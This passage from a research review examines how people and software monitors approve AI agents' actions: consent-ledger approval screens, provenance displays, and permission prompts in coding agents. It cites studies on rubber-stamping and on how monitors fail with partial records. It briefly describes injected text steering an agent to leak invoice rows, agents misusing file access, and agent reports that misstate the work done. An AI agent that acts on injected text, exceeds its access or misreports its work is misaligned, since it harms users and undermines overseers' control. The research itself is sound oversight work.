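The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. "Allowed" would be wrong in the first history, and "violation" would be wrong in the second. If the monitor must return a verdict by a deadline, it can avoid a false one only by returning "unknown". The proof assumes that the evidence comes from at least two sources and that messages can arrive arbitrarily late. An agent with a single reliable recorder might avoid the problem, but one that uses separate mail, file and calendar services probably wouldn't.

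Software can detect some of the gaps. If each service numbers its events, a monitor that receives numbers 7 and 9 can detect that 8 is missing. If the service also regularly sends its latest number, the monitor can detect when the last event is missing. Neither method would reveal the sources of a hand-typed budget summary.

In Kekatos and colleagues' design, evidence of a violation stands even if other records are missing. Hossain and colleagues' rule lists incomplete lineage first, so if the monitor applies the conditions in order, it answers "unknown" even when it has already found a link to forbidden data. This makes sense for "summary totals only", because the missing record might be the step in which the agent added up the rows, but less so for a rule such as "send nothing derived from the payroll sheet", which a single recorded link is enough to break.

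*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) has a test that covers both situations. A violation counts as supported only if every history that fits the records breaks the rule. Removing records can therefore change a verdict to "unknown", but never from "allowed" to "violation" or the reverse.

### Four rules for the screen

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger around four rules:

1. Restate the user's restriction in the user's own words.
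2. Show the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient that the monitor recorded, and check again if any of them change after the review.
3. State the combined consequence of the action and the steps that led to it.
4. Link each claim to its evidence, and show any gaps in that evidence.

In the invoice case, the user's restriction appears at the top of the screen, followed by the file's history and the details of the pending transfer. Just above the approval buttons is the combined consequence, which begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the two events that support this statement and lets the reviewer open them. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the restriction.

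The statement would be clearer if it said "contains rows copied from the invoices". A file of totals would also be "built from" invoice rows, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude from the current wording that nothing was wrong. The statement also leaves out the vendor's note, which led the agent to copy the rows. Under robust declassification, the note's influence would be a reason to refuse even if the auditor were normally allowed to see the rows.

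The first rule is harder to apply to Ana's memo because Ana never stated a restriction. The relevant restriction is Ben's, so the screen would have to show that only Ana and Ben may read the payroll sheet. The consequence might then read: "This memo draws on a budget summary that your agent made from Ben's payroll sheet. Sending it would let the supplier read the memo."

### The experiment

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third added the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

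After two practice rounds, each person reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some came at the end of 12-step tasks. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations.

| Result | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
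| Benign requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

About three quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts rather than from the way the ledger rearranged them. People found the two detailed screens much more demanding than the plain prompt and approved slightly fewer benign requests when using them.

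The comparison between the log and the ledger is the best test of the design, because both screens contained the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent credible interval, which probably contains the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the ledger prevents more unsafe approvals than a log does.

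The gain in comprehension is uncertain for the same reason. The evidence that the ledger saved time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The ledger also did not improve decisions about violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests (23 percent) with each screen. This is close to the overall rate with the ledger but well below the overall rate with the log, so people using the log did better than usual on these requests. With so few decisions, this may be chance.

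Ana's memo has this kind of dependency because the payroll data reached it through the budget summary. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a history too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. For Ana, the derivation could be one line, "Ben's payroll sheet → budget summary → this memo", with each name linked to its file. Nobody has tested whether this would help.

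People's confidence matched their accuracy best with the ledger. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result. The score fell from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. Someone who always reported being 50 percent sure would score 0.25. Clearer displays don't always have this effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who missed an error were more confident with the improved display.

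### Testing the monitor

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. In real use, a statement could be wrong or omit the fact that mattered, and a reviewer might trust it anyway. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately faulty statements. They also tested how often the monitor itself finds violations.

The researchers tested the monitor on 120 scripted violations and 120 matched benign requests. It raised an alert for 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It raised alerts for five of the benign requests and returned "unknown" for two. It detected 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so connecting events across a task was harder for the software too.

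A separate test used the monitor to control two agents, running on the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It compared approving every request, as a rubber-stamping user would, with blocking alerts and unknowns. Blocking reduced attack runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for the Llama agent, and from 58 to 7 for the Qwen agent. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 benign tasks.

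The researchers then removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder, using the first agent for the runs in the last column:

| Version or condition | Cumulative violations found, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Unsafe effects despite blocking, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No cumulative state | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No check against the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
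| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Partial records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Removing the lineage links lowered the share of cumulative violations found from 86 to 60 percent, and partial records lowered it to 64 percent. But far fewer unsafe effects got through with partial records than without lineage links, probably because the monitor could often detect that something was missing and return "unknown", which blocked the action. A monitor without lineage links has no comparable warning, because its records may look complete without them.

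Blocking unknowns interferes with benign tasks when many records are missing. The first agent completed 83 percent of its benign tasks with full records and 77 percent with partial ones. False alerts also rose from five to eight. With full records, the monitor had raised an alert or answered "unknown" for only seven benign requests, so it must have allowed at least one of the eight. Removing records therefore changed the verdict on that request from allowed to alert, which the rule in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* forbids. A missing record of the agent adding up some rows could have this effect.

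### A thousand requests

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far larger share than an office would normally see. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment. With the ledger, they would approve about 2 of the unsafe requests (0.242 × 10) and refuse about 140 of the benign ones (0.142 × 990).

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | Benign requests refused, of 990 |
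|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.5 | 83 |
| Exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| Full log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Only about one refusal in 20 would be correct on any of these screens. Replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests and refuse 58 more benign ones, or roughly 19 for each unsafe request stopped. This could be worthwhile for payroll data, since a leaked memo can't be taken back and Ana can resend one that was delayed, but it would be hard to justify for calendar invitations.

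Overall accuracy would be misleading here because it depends on the share of requests that are unsafe. In the experiment, approvers were 81 percent accurate with the ledger and 68 percent with the plain prompt. If only 1 percent of requests were unsafe, accuracy would be 86 percent with the ledger and 91 percent with the plain prompt, while someone who approved everything would score 99 percent.

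Automated detectors have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use a standard formula to adjust for it. If a share π of cases are attacks, and a detector flags a share T of attacks and F of harmless cases, the proportion of its alerts that are correct is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases in the evaluations they audited. One detector they tested themselves would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one if 2 percent of sessions contained a successful attack. Similarly, 96 percent of the alerts from Hossain and colleagues' monitor were correct in its test, but only 18 percent would be correct if 1 percent of requests were unsafe.

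### Why the real figures could differ

People's error rates would probably change if unsafe requests became rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and typically raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

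If approvers behave the same way, they would pass more than 2 unsafe requests and refuse fewer than 140 benign ones. For example, if reviewers could tell unsafe requests from benign ones as well as the ledger group but missed half of the unsafe ones, five unsafe requests would pass. Under the usual statistical model for such tasks, these reviewers would refuse only about 4 percent of the benign requests, or about 38.

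Reading a request is different from searching an image, and the effect was stronger in studies that gave people feedback after every decision, which approvers seldom get. But *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found a similar effect with email, where attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1 percent of messages than when they made up 5 or 20 percent. Long sessions may add to the problem, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many earlier prompts.

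An office's results would also depend on which kinds of overreach were common there. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant, based on a plain description. They allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the assigned task, or 40 percent, close to the 43 percent for exact arguments in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was traveling.

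Real approvers also know more than the volunteers did and have more at stake. Ana might notice that a staffing figure doesn't belong in a letter about an order, but she wants the letter to go out.

### Choosing which requests a person sees

Instead of having a person review every request, Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and asking a person about the unknowns, with the missing evidence shown on the screen. Another option is to ask the person about alerts as well. The next table shows estimated results for the same 1,000 requests, using the monitor's rates with complete records and the ledger group's rates for human decisions.

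| Arrangement | Questions for a person | Unsafe requests that pass | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | 2.4 | 140 |
| Software blocks alerts and unknowns | 0 | 0.6 | 58 |
| Software blocks alerts, a person reviews unknowns | 17 | 0.7 | 44 |
| A person reviews alerts and unknowns | 67 | 2.9 | 8 |

In the last arrangement, about one in seven of the requests that reach a person would be unsafe, so rarity would be much less of a problem. If software instead blocked every alert and unknown and asked a person about everything else, only about one in 1,600 of those remaining requests would be unsafe, and a reviewer would have little reason to keep paying close attention. As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox.

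These estimates are rough. The monitor's rates come from scripted cases in which someone had written down the restriction. The estimates also assume that people would judge flagged requests as accurately as they judged the mixed set in the experiment, though the benign requests that trigger an alert are probably the hardest to recognize as benign. And Ana's agent may not have complete records of how it made the budget summary.

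## Magentic-UI and PaperTrail: whether seeing sources makes people better checkers

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers decided whether an agent could take its next action. More often, researchers have asked people to judge whether an agent's finished work is correct, using a record of its steps or sources. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three such studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

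### Small errors in a long record

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Magentic-UI showed them the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and they could correct the agent as it worked. Even so, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 appetizer lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

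In the most common aquarium error, which occurred in six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. This is a good reason to record an action's actual effect, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, rather than rely on the agent's description.

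Participants found the record repetitive and hard to follow again after looking away. Several examined the steps only when the final answer looked odd. That would be a poor way to check Ana's memo, because a memo can leak payroll data without looking odd.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation view explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had apparently met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. Participants used each display to judge three answers, two of which were wrong.

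| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification but also took longest with it, partly because they kept returning to the full record to understand what the agent had done. Each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Participants ranked the full record as the most useful for checking, even though they liked it least.

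### Faster, but no better at catching errors

The final interface combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record.

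Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18). Working back from the paper's averages gives the counts behind those percentages:

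| Result | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new interface didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer rejections of correct answers.

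The change in confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary record were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so their doubt gave them some reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface because confidence in accepted wrong answers rose sharply (g = 0.85). The samples are small, though, and the 95 percent interval for the time saving includes zero, while the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

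The check marks may help explain why the ledger in Hossain and colleagues' experiment didn't have this effect. The ledger's statements were all correct, whereas the Magentic-UI researchers based the check marks on the agent's own account and marked a requirement as met even when the agent was wrong. A lineage display could mislead Ana in the same way if it put a green check beside "no confidential sources" because the agent had reported none.

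### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". In the aquarium task, the right method was to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes, but the answer was still wrong because one of the prices was an estimate. Comparing an agent's plan with your own can reveal a bad method, but it doesn't test whether each step worked.

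Many participants in the third study also checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed a mistake elsewhere. For Ana's memo, the steps would be to open the budget summary, read the supplier's email, draft a reply and send it, all of which she asked for. The problem is inside the summary, and a list of steps from this task wouldn't reveal it.

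Summaries that agents write about their own work probably make this worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further the work departed from the original plan, the more the report resembled the plan, although reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the work. A reader might then approve a sensible plan that the agent hadn't followed.

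Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. High school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different beside the answer. The paper's accuracy figures imply these rates:

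| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. However, most of the increase in acceptance was for right answers, and gaps of two or five points between groups this small could be chance. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, and an approval screen could easily do something similar by showing a reason against sending the memo next to the agent's reason for sending it: "This draws on Ben's payroll sheet, which the supplier may not read." The failed label check already supplies that reason, so no model has to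 generate one.

### Less trust, the same edits

PaperTrail breaks a model's answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches them, so that a reader can see the evidence for each claim and find unsupported statements as well as relevant findings that the answer left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to each edit two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one using PaperTrail and the other using ordinary citations that opened the cited passage.

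Average trust in the model fell from 4.22 with citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail on a seven-point scale, but people kept about as much of the model's text. Reliance scores, which measure how closely the edited text matched the model's draft (1 means no edits), were 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail.

They had reasons for this besides carelessness. They were supposed to finish each task in about 20 minutes, each new answer took around 90 seconds, and several found the screen cluttered. One said the time limit led them to depend more on the AI and check less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the edits. Someone who checks a paragraph and finds it correct has no reason to change it, and two people can change the same number of words while only one fixes the errors.

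Other experiments on citations have had mixed results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations offering weak support can also increase trust.

An approver's doubt is useful only if they can do something practical about it. If Ana feels uneasy about the memo but has two minutes and one prominent "Approve" button, she may well press it. A button that sends the question to Ben would make it easier for her to act on her doubt.

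### How much of a source to show

A full source may be too long to read, and a short extract may omit what matters. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that looks for a small set of sentences that is enough to reproduce a model's answer. A set of sentences counts as provenance if the model, given only those sentences, produces an answer equivalent to the one it gives from the full text. The set is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

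Eight people rated this provenance for questions about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They gave it 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by a standard search method. They judged it to have the right amount of information 82 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for those passages. When they had no provenance, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

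Even minimal provenance was hard to interpret when it was long. Participants suggested highlighting the sentences that mattered and linking them to parts of the answer. Short extracts could also be ambiguous. One listed an "involved officer" in a police report without making clear whether that officer had used force. The study collected ratings, so it doesn't establish whether BLIP made people better at spotting wrong answers.

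Showing approvers only minimal provenance before a release could also be dangerous. Like Siddiqui and colleagues' redrafting method, BLIP finds enough text to support an answer, which may not be all the text that shaped it. If one line of the budget summary is enough to reproduce the memo's staffing total, BLIP could return only that line. It also works on a single model call, so it wouldn't reach the payroll sheet. BLIP would be more useful for shortening the extract from each source after a lineage record had identified every source.

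### Opening a source or taking it away

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest tested design to an expandable lineage display. A reader clicks a sentence in an AI-written answer, chooses one of its claims, and sees excerpts that support or contradict it. If an excerpt cites another paper, the reader can open the relevant passage from that paper in place.

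Fifteen graduate and medical students used both this interface and a chat interface for asking questions about the same papers. They then rewrote a claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used scored the rewritten claims 4.0 on average with the expandable display and 2.9 with the chat. Thirteen of the 15 chose to view supporting evidence from the second level. The students also remembered more of this evidence with the expandable display, but the researchers had picked the test items from that display, which favoured it.

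This is encouraging for Ana's memo, where the payroll sheet is also one level below the immediate source. But these students had ten minutes for each claim and were told to examine the evidence. Ana might never open the budget summary, because it is her own file and seems familiar.

An older design instead lets the reader remove a source. In *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020) built a graph for intelligence analysts using PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording which people or programs produced each item and what they produced it from. They added their own vocabulary, DIVE, for judgments about how reliable each item is.

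In their fictional example, an analyst checks a claim that a ship, the *Lady Ada*, was in the United States. Three sets of evidence support it, simplified here:

- the ship's transponder signal and a location program
- a news report, name-recognition software and a pattern-matching program
- a Twitter post, name-recognition software and a pattern-matching program

The claim is supported as long as at least one set is intact. If the analyst switches off data that the ship reported about itself, the first set fails but the other two remain. If the analyst also switches off the name-recognition software, all the sets fail and the claim is no longer supported. The graph updates to show this.

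With a similar control, Ana could switch off the payroll sheet and see that the staffing total depends on it but the delivery week doesn't, so she would know what to cut. However, the software would need a record of each sentence's sources, and an agent's records often link only whole files. Where that detail is missing, the software could have the model redraft the memo without the payroll data. Unlike cutting text alone, redrafting can also lift the restriction.

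Friedman and colleagues didn't test their interface on users. They also assumed that every program logs its work completely, and warned that the results could mislead people if one doesn't.

### A correct answer can still be a leak

In all of these studies, people judged whether an answer was right or a claim well supported. Approving a release is a different decision, because leaking an accurate salary is worse than leaking an invented one. Additional sources can also be a reason to withhold a claim. Three independent documents make a staffing figure more believable, but each may have an owner who hasn't agreed to its release.

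None of these experiments measured whether people could tell that a recipient shouldn't receive some data, or that an attacker's text had influenced a message. Magentic-UI does ask for approval before irreversible actions, but the second and third studies tested only how well people checked finished answers. Unlike Ana, who can't look up whether Ben would agree, participants in the third study could use a browser. Many redid the task, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

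A reasonable process seems likely to persuade approvers too, because lineage shows how something came about. A neat chain of familiar files might reassure Ana that the agent had been careful. But her task is narrower in one respect, because a failed label check can direct her to the file that caused it. Someone checking the aquarium calculation had to search the whole record for a possible mistake.

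### Four ways to show the memo's history

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different kinds of supporting information for judging AI answers. The main ways to show lineage that runs through several files are a log, a graph, an expandable tree and a consequence statement.

The newest graph design, *LEDGER* (2026, unrelated to the Cumulative Consent Ledger), arranges an agent's session in layers, with the recorded events at the bottom. A model groups these events into pieces of evidence and larger steps, then links them. The model can make mistakes, so a reviewer should trust the upper layers less than the recorded events.

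| Display | What Ana would see | Tests with people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | every recorded event in time order | approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment; answers in Magentic-UI | related events may be far apart |
| Graph | all five items in the memo's lineage, joined by arrows | only a flowchart of steps, in Magentic-UI | becomes crowded |
| Expandable tree | the summary and the email, each of which opens to show its own sources | one extra level of scientific papers, by Kambhamettu and colleagues | she may not open the right branch |
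| Consequence statement | one sentence about what the supplier would receive | approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment | may omit or misstate a step |

Only the log and the consequence statement have been compared directly in a test of approvals. Hossain and colleagues couldn't establish that the statement led to fewer unsafe approvals than the log.

Trees and graphs differ most when files share sources. If the payroll sheet had fed into three summaries, a graph would show it once and a tree three times. Trees also grow quickly. If every item has two inputs, a tree can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries ten levels down, far more than anyone would open by hand.

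The labels could solve much of this problem. They already show which sources the supplier may not read, so the software could open only the branch that leads to the payroll sheet. Ana would see a consequence statement first, then the short path behind it, and could open the full log to check either. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study asked for this kind of overview with details underneath, but nobody has tested the combination for releases.

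The choice of approval buttons also matters. When Magentic-UI paused for approval of an action, four of the 12 people in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or refusing. Ana, for example, might want to request a redraft of the memo based only on the supplier's email.

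## Permission prompts in coding agents: evidence of approval without review

Coding agents provide the most evidence on how people answer approval prompts in everyday work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode it asks permission first, so a developer can face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 percent.

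### What an approval rate can't show

A 97 percent approval rate can come from rubber-stamping or from careful review of requests that are nearly all harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones, has the same approval rate as a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every dangerous one.

Automated reviewers approve actions about as often as human reviewers do, even though they don't get tired. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding agent, blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks. Fixed rules and other safeguards handle most routine actions first, so the actions that reach the reviewer are probably riskier than average.

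The same Claude Code users who refuse 3 percent of permission requests reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. This suggests that they approve some permission requests without review, though a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let more actions run without approval but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. This kind of supervision can work for code because a developer can usually reverse a bad edit. But if Ana reads the memo only after the agent has sent it, the supplier may already have read it.

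### One dangerous command per person

To measure attention, researchers need requests that they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer. The published totals imply this breakdown:

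| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89 percent. A person checking the commands that the automated reviewer allowed would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones it missed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

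Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why automated review would become the default. The testers' own files were also not at risk. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better, and people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action allowed 94 percent of the actions their task needed but only 40 percent of the others. The poor performance of Anthropic's testers therefore does not mean that people can't judge such requests. Reviewing requests was the task in both experiments, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get some coding done.

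### Damaged files and disabled prompts

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. Of these reports, 158 described harm that had happened, and the rest described a working attack or a weakness.

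User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some cases fell into both groups.

The 80 cases are not quite rubber-stamping, because many developers turn prompts off altogether (they call this "YOLO mode") to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Clearer wording can't help developers who never see a prompt. Turning prompts off seems to be common, since Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

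In the other 31 cases, even an attentive user might have made the wrong decision. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. A build command can run a malicious component that reads the user's login keys. The prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files, much as a request to send a memo doesn't show where the memo's contents came from.

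These counts don't show how often poor review causes harm, because people post about accidents but seldom about the times they read a prompt and refused. Most cases also had other causes. The model contributed to 168 and the agent's software to 218. Leaked secrets, which made up 17 percent of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, are the closest match to Ana's memo because no backup can undo a leak.

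### What developers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
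| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Is more likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The volunteers may also have had stronger views about permissions than most developers.

The answer about read-only access matters most for releases. Private data enters an agent's work when the agent reads files, but a developer worried about damage has good reason to allow reading because it changes nothing on the computer. Ana's agent did no damage when it opened the budget summary, but that step brought the payroll data into the memo. Only 26 percent of respondents said they watch which files the agent reads.

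### Four causes of rubber-stamping

An approver may have too many requests to review. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, and another said there was no way to go through them all. Approvers like these might make good decisions if they had fewer to make.

Extra time won't help if the prompt contains too little information. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Among survey respondents, 3 percent correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so many people who read the screen would have misunderstood it.

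Habit can lead people to approve even a short, clear request. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, presumably because they were used to clicking through those.

People who are trying to find real problems also miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

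The decline among Anthropic's testers could reflect tiredness, habit or a growing impression that every command was safe, and these causes are hard to separate. But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Whether people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its subject and how it appears.

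### Asking less often

YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, postpones most decisions by keeping an agent's file changes in a temporary area. This lets the agent run commands without asking about each one. At the end, the user sees which files changed and decides whether to keep the changes. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive.

On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed fewer user responses and matched the usual 99 percent success rate. On 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the remaining 3. YoloFS addresses both the number of prompts and their lack of information, although a user could accept the final list of changes without reading it.

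Postponing the decision is less useful for a release, because holding the memo in an outbox until Ana has checked it amounts to an ordinary approval prompt. Labels can also reduce the number of requests by identifying actions that need no approval, as they did in Prudentia.

### Rules that people write themselves

Yan tested whether people could make these decisions in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the user's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages.

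One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed some of them to the person. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Result | Person decides on everything | Model screens first | Person writes rules |
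|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked less overreach than deciding on every action, by an adjusted 20.1 percentage points (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. People had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

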